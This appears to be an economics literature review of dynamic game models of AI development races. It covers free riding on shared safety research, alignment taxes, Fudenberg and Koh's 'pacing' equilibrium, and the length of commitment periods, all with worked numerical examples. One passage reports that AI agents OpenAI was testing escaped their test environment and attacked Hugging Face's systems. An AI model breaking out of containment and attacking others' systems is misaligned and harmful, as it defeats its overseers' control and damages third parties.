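Tan also writes of preemption, but unlike in the capacity game, each side chooses only when to deploy. The value of AGI changes at random, regardless of what either side invests, while the chance that the system is safe rises with the time spent on research. The race ends once one side deploys, so there is no later investment to discourage. The model may help explain why a developer would release a system too early, but we can't use it to determine whether developers build too many data centres.

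The choice between committing and reacting also arises in decisions about timing. In a 1981 model by Reinganum, firms commit in advance to dates for adopting a new technology. The first to adopt can earn more than the second, because the second can't bring its date forward. Fudenberg and Tirole pointed out in 1985 that if firms can respond to each other, the second has an incentive to adopt earlier. Each then tries to move just before the other, until going first is worth no more than going second. Tan uses the same condition to find the point at which someone deploys.

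## Investment in shared safety knowledge

A developer can benefit from a rival's safety research, whereas a rival's factories and weapons usually hurt it. If one developer publishes a reliable test for whether an AI system is hiding what it can do, the test becomes shared safety knowledge because every developer can run it. A filter that stops one company's model from explaining how to make a weapon is a private safeguard because it applies only to that model.

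Shared and private safety knowledge differ in who can use them. Rivals may still benefit from a private safeguard if it prevents a disaster that would have harmed them too. A developer can make private knowledge shared by publishing it.

Shared safety knowledge is a public good. One developer's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to the others, and a developer can use it without having invested in it. Each developer therefore has an incentive to free ride on the others' investment.

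### Free riding on a common stock

Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, found that free riding gets worse when contributors can react to what others have given. In their model, contributions add up to a common stock that benefits everyone. If people base their contributions on the size of this stock, anyone who gives more today can expect the others to give less later, so each person can free ride on future contributions as well as current ones.

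An example with two developers illustrates the size of the effect. Let X be the stock of shared safety knowledge. Each developer gains 0.2X − 0.03X² a year from it and loses ½u² a year by contributing at a rate of u. Ten percent of the knowledge goes out of date each year, and the discount rate is also 10 percent.

One more unit of knowledge is worth 0.2 − 0.06X a year to each developer. To keep the stock constant, the two have to replace 0.1X a year between them, so each contributes 0.05X, which is also its marginal cost. If both have committed to their contributions, the long-run stock satisfies

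0.2 × 0.05X = 0.2 − 0.06X

which gives X = 2.86. If the developers decided together, they would count the benefit to both of them. The right-hand side would double, and the stock would be 3.08.

For developers that react, a quadratic value function gives the rule

contribution = 0.4 − 0.1X

and the stock settles at 2.67. Another unit of knowledge is worth 0.133 to A at that point, whichever developer produced it. But if A produces one more unit, B contributes 0.1 less a year. The strategic effect is therefore 0.133 × (−0.1) = −0.013 a year, which takes away a third of the 0.04 a year that A would otherwise gain from the unit.

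| Illustrative result | Joint decision | Open-loop | Markov perfect, linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run stock | 3.08 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| Each developer's first contribution, starting from no knowledge | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Years until the stock reaches 2 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Each developer's discounted payoff, starting from no knowledge | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.40 |

The long-run stocks in the two equilibria differ by only 7 percent, but developers that react take almost a year longer to reach a stock of 2. If they need the knowledge before they build a dangerous system, the delay could matter more than the difference in long-run stocks.

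The strategic effect was also negative in the arms model, where it saved both countries money. Here it makes both developers worse off, because they would contribute too little even without it.

A government could correct this by subsidising contributions, but it would need to know which equilibrium the developers are in. In *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods and Optimal Steady-State Subsidies*, Yanase (2006) finds that the best subsidy follows a simple rule if contributors commit, but depends on the economy in a complicated way if they react. In the example, two developers that commit reach the efficient stock if the government pays half of the marginal cost of contributing, whatever the discount rate or the benefits of safety knowledge. Developers that react need a subsidy of two thirds of that cost, and this share changes with how strongly they react.

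### Rules that reward contributions

The main objection to Fershtman and Nitzan's result is that it depends on linear strategies. Wirl (1996), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods: extension to nonlinear strategies*, reexamined the same model and, according to Dockner and Nishimura, found nonlinear Markov strategies that make everyone better off than the linear one does.

The two-developer example suggests how this can work. If both developers use the same smooth rule, the equilibrium conditions tie the long-run stock to the way each developer reacts near it:

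change in each contribution per extra unit of stock = 1.4 − 4 ÷ X

At a stock of 2.67, the slope of each developer's contribution with respect to the stock is −0.1, as in the linear rule. At 2.86 the slope is zero, so neither developer reacts to changes in the stock, and the stock is the same as under commitment. At 2.9 the slope is +0.02, so each developer contributes slightly more when the stock is larger, and one that cuts back can expect the other to cut back too.

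Rules of this kind can hold the stock steady at any level up to about 2.96. Above that, the developers would react so strongly that any increase in the stock would lead to further increases. If the discount rate were 1 percent instead of 10, the limit would be 3.17, close to the 3.19 that the developers would choose together.

As in the climate game, such rules may not work at every level of the stock. The rule that leads to a stock of 2.9 works near that level, but if the stock rose above about 3, both developers following the rule would contribute more and more without limit.

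Dockner and Nishimura reverse the ranking in *Private Investment of a Public Project*. In their model, every unit contributed costs the same. If interest and depreciation on a unit come to 0.20 a year and each of two players gains 0.16 a year from it, the players together gain 0.32, but neither will pay for the unit alone, so nobody contributes in the open-loop equilibrium.

Suppose each player contributes 0.04 more a year for every additional unit in the stock. A player that adds a unit gains 0.16 from the unit itself and 0.04 from the other player's response, which exactly covers the cost. Dockner and Nishimura show that rules like this can keep the stock at its efficient level without threats that depend on memory.

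But the players only break even, so each would do equally well by contributing nothing. Dockner and Nishimura's formulas also imply that the efficient stock is unstable, since a small shortfall grows at the rate of interest. Their result proves that players can sustain more investment by reacting to the stock than by committing to a plan in advance, but it gives little reason to expect AI developers to coordinate in this way.

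Contributions can also encourage each other because they are more useful together. For example, a method for reading a model's internal workings may be worth more once someone else has built test cases to check it on. If each developer's yearly benefit is changed to 0.02X + 0.0015X², every unit of knowledge makes the next one more valuable. The open-loop stock is again 2.86, but the stock under linear Markov rules is now 3.11, because each developer contributes more as the stock grows. The developers still free ride, since they would choose a stock of 10 if they decided together.

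A project that pays off mainly on completion creates a similar incentive, because a contribution is worth more when others have nearly finished it. Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, study contributors who see only the total contributed so far. If they are patient, have similar preferences and have plenty of time, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project. The result is not about Markov strategies, because players may respond to the whole history of past totals.

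How well Fershtman and Nitzan's pessimism applies therefore depends on what kind of safety knowledge is missing. It fits a field where each new finding adds less than the last, but less well one where researchers are still assembling a set of tools that work only in combination.

### Safeguards that cost speed

Nobody else can use a private safeguard, so developers don't free ride on it in the same way. But building one takes researchers and chips that could have made the developer's AI more capable, which Tan calls an "alignment tax". Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, treat this as a choice of how to divide resources between performance and safety, and note that a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance.

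*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a very simple version of the argument. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and assumes that alignment work, which aims to make AI behave as its developers intend, slows the growth of capability. Each country therefore does as little alignment work as it can. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because safety isn't part of the formula for security. A country that also feared an accident with its own system would do some safety work even during a race.

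Once developers care about both, each has a stock of capability and a stock of safety, and B can respond to A's safety work in two ways. Its investment in capability may change, and so may its investment in safety. The strategic effect on A's safety work is then a sum:

(value to A of B's capability × change in B's capability investment) + (value to A of B's safety × change in B's safety investment)

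Suppose each unit of B's capability lowers A's payoff by 2, and each unit of B's safety raises it by 0.6 by making a shared disaster less likely. When A becomes one unit safer, B has less to fear from losing and invests 0.05 less a year in capability, which raises A's payoff by 0.10. B also relies on A's caution and invests 0.1 less in safety, which lowers A's payoff by 0.06. The net gain is 0.04, so A does more safety work than it would if B had committed to its investments in advance. If B cut its safety investment by 0.2 instead, A would have a net loss of 0.02 and would do less safety work than if B had committed.

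Either response could also go the other way. B might speed up because A's safety work has slowed A down, or it might copy A's safeguards because customers now expect them. A's investment in capability also has a two-part strategic effect, and it competes with safety investment for the same resources. No general rule can therefore rank the open-loop and Markov equilibria. A modeller has to solve for both and then calculate the risk from all four stocks.

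Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), shows why safety work might slow a rival down. A leading team chooses its spending on capability and safety, and a second team sees those choices before making its own. The leader can discourage the follower by spending more on capability, which makes the race harder to win, or more on safety, which gives the follower less to fear from losing. In equilibrium, both kinds of spending can be higher than a social planner would choose.

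Each of Currie's teams chooses only once, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### What the AI models let developers choose

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states make repeated choices as they race to use a new technology for strategic advantage. Each state's only stock is its knowledge of the technology, which has three levels. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level whatever it does, so neither state invests in safety or capability.

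Each state chooses whether to deploy the technology and which version to deploy. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A state can reduce this risk by deploying a less powerful version, or avoid it by waiting until it reaches the top level, where deployment is safe.

Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states use the same rule and never choose at random. When several exist, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

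Even in the best case, safer technology can make the race more dangerous. Suppose that losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster and that one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and they deploy a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. With the draft's other example values, its formulas give an overall disaster risk of about 4 percent. If researchers cut the risk per deployment from 22 to 16 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17 percent.

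In Gan's model, better safety research also led labs to race harder, but the risk still fell. The results differ partly because Gan's labs adjust their research shares gradually, while these states jump from waiting to deploying.

If a lagging state badly wants to avoid losing and its older technology has a fair chance of success, it will take risks while it is behind and become more careful if it catches up. A laggard with little hope of winning doesn't deploy at all, so the risk rises as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues obtain similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although neither state then needs to hurry to stop the other from deploying something dangerous.

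In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager study a leader that can share its knowledge. Each state again has one stock of knowledge, but it must now pay for research, which sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. The laggard can use the leader's knowledge without this risk because the leader has already tested it. The leader can therefore offer discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to do no research, and each threatens to race if the other cheats. In one example, this deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers not to share.

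This agreement depends on memory, so it isn't Markov perfect. Stafford and Trager don't model investment in safety, but they expect that a laggard that stops racing would be under less pressure to neglect safety.

Another approach models danger as building up over time. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. Unsafe development always has a higher payoff in the current round, but it raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses such a race when companies have only two strategies, always safe or always unsafe.

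If always being unsafe carries a 60 percent chance of losing everything, two safe companies each expect to earn 59, and one that switched to the unsafe plan would expect 49, so both being safe is an equilibrium. Both being unsafe is also an equilibrium, because each expects 27 and one that switched to the safe plan would get 5. Both plans are open-loop strategies, but establishing a full open-loop equilibrium would also require checking plans that mix safe and unsafe rounds. Players in the experiment did react to falling behind, as the paper's title indicates.

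Two further models are useful for comparison. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), players invest in both performance and safety, and doing both together can cost more or less than doing each separately. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a contest between attack and defence in which capability accumulates but each side's actions stay constant, and it explicitly does not claim to find a closed-loop equilibrium.

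| Model | What builds up | Choice about safety | Solution concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | One level of knowledge for each state | Which version to deploy, and when | Markov perfect equilibrium |
| Stafford and Trager | One stock of knowledge for each state | No safety investment, only research and sharing | Equilibria with threats that depend on the past |
| Currie | Computing power, up to a threshold | Safety spending, chosen once | The leader chooses and the follower replies |
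| *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* | Performance and safety | Investment in both | Subgame perfect equilibrium |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Each company's own risk | Always safe or always unsafe | Nash equilibrium between fixed plans |
| *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* | Capability in attack and defence | Constant actions | Static best replies |
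| Gan | Capability and safety knowledge | One research share, fixed at the start | Nash equilibrium between fixed shares |

Gan's model would be better for comparing the two equilibria, because the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises regardless of what the firms do. A modeller could find the open-loop equilibrium by having each lab commit in advance to a research share for each month, and then find the Markov perfect equilibrium by letting each lab choose its share again after seeing every lab's capability and safety knowledge.

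## Restraint when both sides face the same catastrophe

A developer can also reduce the risk of a disaster by waiting for safety to catch up. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to do this and called it "pacing the frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

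### Capability, safety and profit

The model's two firms choose speeds between 0 and 1, while the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If A is a firm's own capability and B is its rival's, the firm's profit per unit of time is

profit = exp(αA − βB)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A firm developing at full speed therefore raises its own profit at the rate α, while a rival at full speed lowers it at the rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain if they advance together.

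While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate λ. In the full model, the hazard can rise with how far that firm is above the threshold, but a constant hazard is simpler and gives the same basic result.

As an example, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and λ = 0.9, where r is the discount rate. If one unit of time is ten years, the discount rate is 30 percent a year and the hazard above the threshold is 9 percent a year. Safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. These values are illustrations, not estimates about AI.

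Suppose both firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) = 0.5 and there is no risk. If both race, profits grow at the rate 1, but the hazard is 0.9. The discounted payoffs, as multiples of initial profit, are

Both pace: 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.400

Both race: 1 ÷ (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345

Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. If a unit of time is ten years, pacing together is worth four years of initial profit, and racing together is worth about three and a half. Racing also carries a 59 percent chance of disaster in the first ten years.

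### If the firms commit in advance

Fudenberg and Koh don't present an open-loop version of this game, but their formulas are enough to calculate one. Suppose B has committed to pacing forever. If A races, its profit grows at 2 from its own progress and shrinks at 0.5 from B's, so racing is worth

1 ÷ (3 − 1.5 + 0.9) = 0.417

This is more than the 0.400 that A gets from pacing, so joint pacing is not an open-loop equilibrium. The table gives A's payoff for each pair of plans.

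| | B has committed to pacing | B has committed to racing |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| A races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other has planned, but both would be better off if both paced. Restraint is especially bad for A when B races, because B is then above the threshold and A faces the full hazard anyway.

A could also choose a more complicated plan, such as racing for a while and then pausing. Part of one of Fudenberg and Koh's proofs rules out any gain from such plans here, holding the rival's path fixed as an open-loop comparison requires. If A ends up one unit less capable than it would have been by racing, its profit is lower by a factor of e². A racing firm moves away from the threshold at a speed of ½, so being one unit less capable shortens A's time in danger by at most two units. That improves its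 chance of survival by at most a factor of e^1.8, too little to offset the lost profit. Racing is therefore the best reply to any fixed path, and joint racing is the only open-loop equilibrium.

Racing against a committed pacer makes A's profit grow faster by (1 − g)α but exposes A to the hazard λ. A gains from racing unless λ is at least (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example.

### If the firms can react

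Fudenberg and Koh build their Markov analysis around two pairs of strategies. Under the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on where it stands:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and advance at speed g once they reach it. If they are above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting costs too much.
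- A firm that is ahead chooses its best reply to a follower that races. It may wait for the follower, race a little further and then wait, or race forever.

Suppose the firms are pacing together and A breaks away at full speed. As soon as B falls behind, it races too, so A never gains a lead. A gets 0.345, the payoff from joint racing, instead of the 0.417 it would have earned if B were committed to pacing. Pacing together yields 0.400, so A has no reason to break away. This assumes that B immediately sees A break away.

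B doesn't have to sacrifice anything to respond this way. Only the leader determines the hazard, so B can increase its profit while it is behind without adding to the risk. B also doesn't have to remember who broke away, because it needs to know only that it is behind.

When B reacts, the growth that A gains by racing falls from (1 − g)α to (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing is therefore an equilibrium once the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. Reaction widens the range of hazards at which firms can pace by

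(1 − g)α − (1 − g)(α − β) = (1 − g)β

which is also 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing fails if the firms commit and survives if they react.

As in the arms model, B's reaction gives A less reason to advance, but here B jumps from half speed to full speed if A has any lead at all.

Fiercer rivalry can therefore make restraint easier. If β rose from 1 to 1.5, B's response would hurt A more, and firms that react could pace at any hazard above 0.25. Firms that commit would still need a hazard of 1, because A could not provoke B. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would be the same.

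### Three levels of risk

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem divides hazards into three ranges. The table shows these ranges for the example, along with the open-loop calculation for firms that start tied at the threshold.

| Hazard | Firms that commit | Firms that react |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Joint racing only | The racing profile is an equilibrium, and no Markov perfect equilibrium has the firms pacing forever |
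| Between 0.5 and 1 | Joint racing only | The racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria | The pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not |

At low hazards, no response from B can deter A from racing. If A races alone, it faces the same hazard as if both raced, and its profit is at least as high because B can't go any faster. A can therefore guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing. At a hazard of 0.4, that payoff is 0.417, which is more than A would get from pacing.

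At high hazards the racing profile fails because a firm with a lead would deviate from it. Suppose A is ahead and at the threshold, B always races, and the hazard is 1.1. By staying there, A avoids all risk until B catches up, which is worth more than the growth it gives up. A firm without a lead can't do this, because a rival that races past it will create the hazard anyway. Committed firms that start level can therefore remain stuck in joint racing however high the hazard is. Even at a hazard of 5, a firm would get 0.125 if it alone planned to pace and 0.143 if it raced.

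A lower hazard can therefore make disaster more likely. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that react can pace without risk. If the hazard fell to 0.4, pacing would no longer be an equilibrium, and two racing firms would have a 33 percent chance of disaster in the first ten years. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect when they made each deployment less risky.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value. The numbers here are based on an example in which the hazard rises steadily from zero and the effective hazard is 0.9.

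Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because pacing firms then give up less growth. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that react can pace if safety advances at least 10 percent as fast as a racing firm, while firms that commit need at least 55 percent. Patience helps only if the hazard rises during the race, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't appear in either cutoff.

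### Seeing a rival is not enough

At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that can see and respond to each other may still race forever. To see why, suppose A is level with the threshold and 0.1 ahead of B, which is a year of full-speed development if a unit of time is ten years. If A paces, B will take two years to catch up. What pacing is worth to A depends on what B does after that:

| A's choice | A's payoff |
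|---|---|
| Race immediately | 0.345 |
| Pace, and B also paces after catching up | 0.370 |
| Pace, but B keeps racing and A then races too | 0.340 |

A can observe how capable B is, but not what B will do once the two are level. If A expects B to keep racing, A will race too, and B will then be right to expect A to race.

With these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile for A if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that B will pace once B catches up. But A loses more by waiting when its lead is larger. If its lead is more than 0.29, which is about three years of full-speed development, A prefers to race even if it is certain that B would pace.

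The leading AI developers are close together by this standard. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But the three-year limit comes from invented numbers, so it isn't evidence that these developers would wait for each other.

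Firms also have to stop racing early enough. In the example, if two level firms have kept racing for more than about 15 months after passing the threshold, they race forever even under the pacing profile. If they stopped, safety would take another 15 months to catch up, and they would be in danger all that time without growing.

Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9 percent the day it announced the delay, which doesn't suggest that investors expected a large loss. But the nonprofit METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a firm can delay one model and still be developing faster than before. The delay also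 doesn't show what Anthropic's competitors would do if they caught up.

Talking might help each firm expect restraint from the other. In the model, pacing needs no binding contract because neither firm gains by abandoning it alone. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that, in the United States, coordinated commitments to slow down could count as agreements between competitors to restrict output. The firms may therefore face legal risks if they discuss which equilibrium to follow, even without a binding contract.

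Letting the firms remember past moves would not help much either. They could agree to pace until one of them stops pacing, and then to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. In the example, that again requires a hazard of at least 0.5. The threat adds nothing because racing is already the worst outcome a firm can credibly impose on its rival.

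Memory can make cooperation more dangerous. If firms are patient enough, they can take turns, with one developing beyond the threshold while the other waits. Both then earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose everyone to a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. The firms in the example are too impatient for this to work.

### How much depends on the assumptions

There are more than two serious AI developers. Extra rivals needn't undermine pacing if all of them respond when one firm breaks away, since together they would hurt that firm more than a single rival could. But a single frontier developer that always races creates the hazard for everyone, and the others can't remove it by slowing down.

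*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, argues that Amodei's plan treats China as a rival that won't stop. It cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard also sprints in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, but the sprint does no harm as long as the laggard slows down after catching up. Their result therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who believes Chinese developers would keep going.

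The model fixes g, the speed of the safety threshold, but developers can raise it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during its delay Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. If such moves raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, the open-loop cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.8, and even committed firms could pace at a hazard of 0.9. But each firm would be tempted to leave this work to the other. And if researchers could learn how to make advanced systems safe only by building them, slowing capability would also slow safety. With g below 0.1, pacing would fail at a hazard of 0.9 even for firms that react.

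Development is free in the model, but the United States and China are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, according to Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026). Adding costs could easily change the comparison. In the example, racing against a committed pacer is worth only 4 percent more than pacing, so committed firms could pace too if the added cost of racing reduced a firm's profit by slightly more than that. But a firm that has already paid for its data centres saves little by leaving them idle, and a laggard that must spend heavily to catch up may not respond to a breakaway at all.

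The profit formula also assumes that each improvement in capability raises profit by the same proportion forever. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, the economist Jason Furman compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster. Most drivers don't care whether a car can do 100 or 500 miles an hour, and most AI users may eventually not need the best model. Furman thinks the best will still matter for cybersecurity and espionage. If α fell from 2 to 1.7 for this reason, pacing would survive even between committed firms.

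Furman expects the risk of AI systems going rogue to be a shared problem, which supports the assumption that a disaster would hurt both firms. Smaller accidents may mainly hurt the firm that causes them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI then paused some of its own training and slowed its other development.

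The difference matters because a firm can avoid a private risk by slowing down alone. Suppose a disaster ended only the profits of a firm above the threshold, and leave aside what A would gain if B failed. Pacing against a racing rival would be worth 0.333 to A, up from 0.256, and racing would still be worth 0.345. At any hazard above 1, A would slow down even if B never did. When the disaster is shared, staying out of the race offers no such protection, as in Tan's model. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* makes the same point about the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

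Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that both firms know the hazard. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei warns of serious danger, while the US President has called fear of AI a "hoax". Suppose A believes the hazard is 0.9 and B believes it is 0.4. B then values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races, and A's best reply is to race too. One optimistic firm at the frontier is therefore enough to prevent pacing. The firms may also keep disagreeing, because they learn nothing directly about the danger of crossing the threshold while they stay at or below it.

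They may also disagree about the threshold. In the model, a firm at or below it is perfectly safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small but never zero, while thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Whether pacing leads to restraint depends on how much risk it removes. If it reduced the hazard only from 0.9 to 0.5, the reduction of 0.4 would be below the cutoff, and the firms would race even if they could react to each other immediately.

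## Between full commitment and instant reaction

In the pacing example, a firm that breaks away never gains a lead because its rival notices and speeds up at once. Real rivals take longer because they must first find out what the firm has done, then be free to change their plans, and then build whatever they decide on.

The first delay is the observation lag, the time between a rival's action and the moment others can see it. The second depends on the period of commitment, which is how long a player must follow a plan before it can choose again. Either can be long while the other is short.

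### How long a plan binds

Reinganum and Stokey (1981), in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, studied firms that draw on one shared deposit, as oil companies might. They published the paper in 1985 with a subtitle about the importance of the period of commitment. Firms in such a model choose either "path" strategies, which are open-loop, or "decision rule" strategies, which are Markov. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2012), in *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas*, summarise the result as showing that users who can commit to paths use the resource efficiently. Users who can't credibly commit use decision rules instead.

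Commitment helps here because, like a property right, it stops a rival from taking part of what A leaves in the ground.

A simpler example than Reinganum and Stokey's shows what happens between the extremes. Two players share a deposit, and each one's yearly payoff is the logarithm of what it extracts, so doubling its extraction always adds the same amount. The discount rate is 10 percent. At the start of each period both players see what is left and commit to extraction paths for the next T years. Then they choose again. While a plan runs, each player lowers its extraction by 10 percent a year, just as permanently committed players would. But whatever remains when the plan expires is open to both, so each starts by taking more than its efficient share:

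extraction at the start of a plan, as a share of the deposit per year = 0.1 ÷ (2 − e^(−0.1T))

The same calculation works for the arms model, with both countries seeing the stocks and making new plans every T years. The last column of the table gives the resulting long-run average stock, using the earlier illustrative numbers.

| Length of each plan | Each player's starting extraction | Deposit left after ten years | Weapons per country in the arms model |
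|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (Markov, linear rules) | 10.0% a year | 14% | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 9.1% | 15% | 7.0 |
| 5 years | 7.2% | 19% | 8.1 |
| 10 years | 6.1% | 23% | 8.8 |
| Forever (open-loop) | 5.0% | 37% | 10.0 |

When players make longer plans, they conserve more of the shared deposit but build larger arsenals. Players who react instantly do as badly as fully committed players would with a deposit 26 percent smaller. With five-year plans, the equivalent loss is 14 percent. In the arms model, a country on a five-year plan buys 0.89 weapons a year at first but only 0.69 by the end, because the weapons it owns when the next plans are made will affect how many its rival plans to buy.

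In both games, one-year plans give nearly the same result as instant reaction. Whether a plan counts as short depends on how fast the stocks change and how heavily players discount the future. In a race where capability doubled every few months, a one-year plan could be a long commitment.

The table also assumes that both players choose on the same dates, and it uses only linear rules for the case of instant reaction. *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources* (Long, 2010) describes a related resource game with one equilibrium in linear rules and a continuum in nonlinear ones. It also reports a review by McMillan and Sinn, who found infinitely many equilibria, most of them with excessive extraction, when oil or gas can seep between neighbouring properties.

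Botelho and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on sharing a resource. Players in groups of six each asked for tokens from a pool of unknown size, for up to ten rounds. If their requests added up to more than the pool held, they got nothing in that round and the game ended. In one version the pool held between 150 and 850 tokens, so the group could have played all ten rounds safely by asking for 25 each. Groups often ended the game immediately, although they lasted longer when they knew more about the size of the pool. The players made a new choice each round and had no way to commit, so the experiment doesn't show how much commitment would have helped.

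### Plans that a player can break at a cost

A plan can be only partly binding while it is in effect. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav let players change their minds as often as they like, but each change lowers that player's payoff. These penalties determine how committed each player is, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance who can commit. They find that each game with two players and two possible actions has a single subgame perfect equilibrium.

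The arms model has more than two actions, but it shows how a switching cost works. Suppose again that A expected B to have 10 weapons and finds 12, and that B will keep to its plan. A new plan would raise A's discounted payoff by 0.13, so A keeps its old plan if cancelling contracts costs it 0.2. If B had 14 weapons, the gain would be 0.50, and A would switch. With this cost, A ignores any surprise smaller than about 2.5 weapons and responds to larger ones.

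A developer with long contracts may behave like an open-loop player in ordinary times and like a Markov player after a shock. Its rival can exploit this by expanding in steps too small to be worth answering, as long as those steps don't add up to a gap large enough to justify a response.

### Construction time

In the arms model, slow construction doesn't delay a rival's response or push the players toward the open-loop result if the countries can see each other's orders. Suppose every weapon takes two years to build. When A orders one more, B can order more too, and the two deliveries arrive almost together. The stock that matters to both is the one they will have in two years, which includes everything on order.

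When weapons take time to build, each country buys less, since it pays now for security that comes later. Countries that commit invest 0.82 a year rather than 1, and countries that react invest 0.57 rather than 0.67. But construction time alone barely changes the relative gap between them. Reacting countries invest 30 percent less than committed ones, compared with 33 percent less when weapons arrive at once.

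The delay matters far more if B can see only finished weapons, because A then keeps its lead for the two years B needs to build weapons in response. It also matters if the race is short. A rival that needs two years to build a data centre can't respond by building one in an 18-month race like Gan's baseline, though it could still reassign chips it already owns.

Construction time can affect investment even when no firm is trying to influence a rival. Suppose two firms sell a product whose price is a demand level minus their total sales, and the demand level is equally likely to be 120 or 40. Capacity costs 30 a unit and is free to use. If the firms can build after they learn the demand level, each builds 30 units when demand is high and 3.3 when it is low, or 16.7 on average. If they must order capacity before they know, each orders 20. They order more than the average because the extra units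 are valuable when demand is high, and when it is low each firm can leave a third of its capacity idle at no further cost. Heavy investment in an industry with long lead times is therefore not evidence of preemption.

### When sight is imperfect or one-sided

Even a binding investment influences a rival only through what the rival learns about it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) separates commitment from observability by letting one player move first while the other observes the move imperfectly. Slight noise in that observation is enough to remove the first mover's advantage.

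The earlier entry example helps explain this result. The established firm built 35 units, and the newcomer saw them and built 17.5. Now suppose the newcomer receives only a rough estimate, which could show any number of units. If it is sure that the established firm builds 35, it will treat an estimate of 30 or 40 as an error and still build 17.5. But if the newcomer will build 17.5 regardless, the established firm would rather build 26.25 than 35. The newcomer can work this out too, so it will not expect 35. As long as neither firm chooses at random, each firm's best choice matches what the other expects only when both build 23.3 units, the same result as when they move at the same time.

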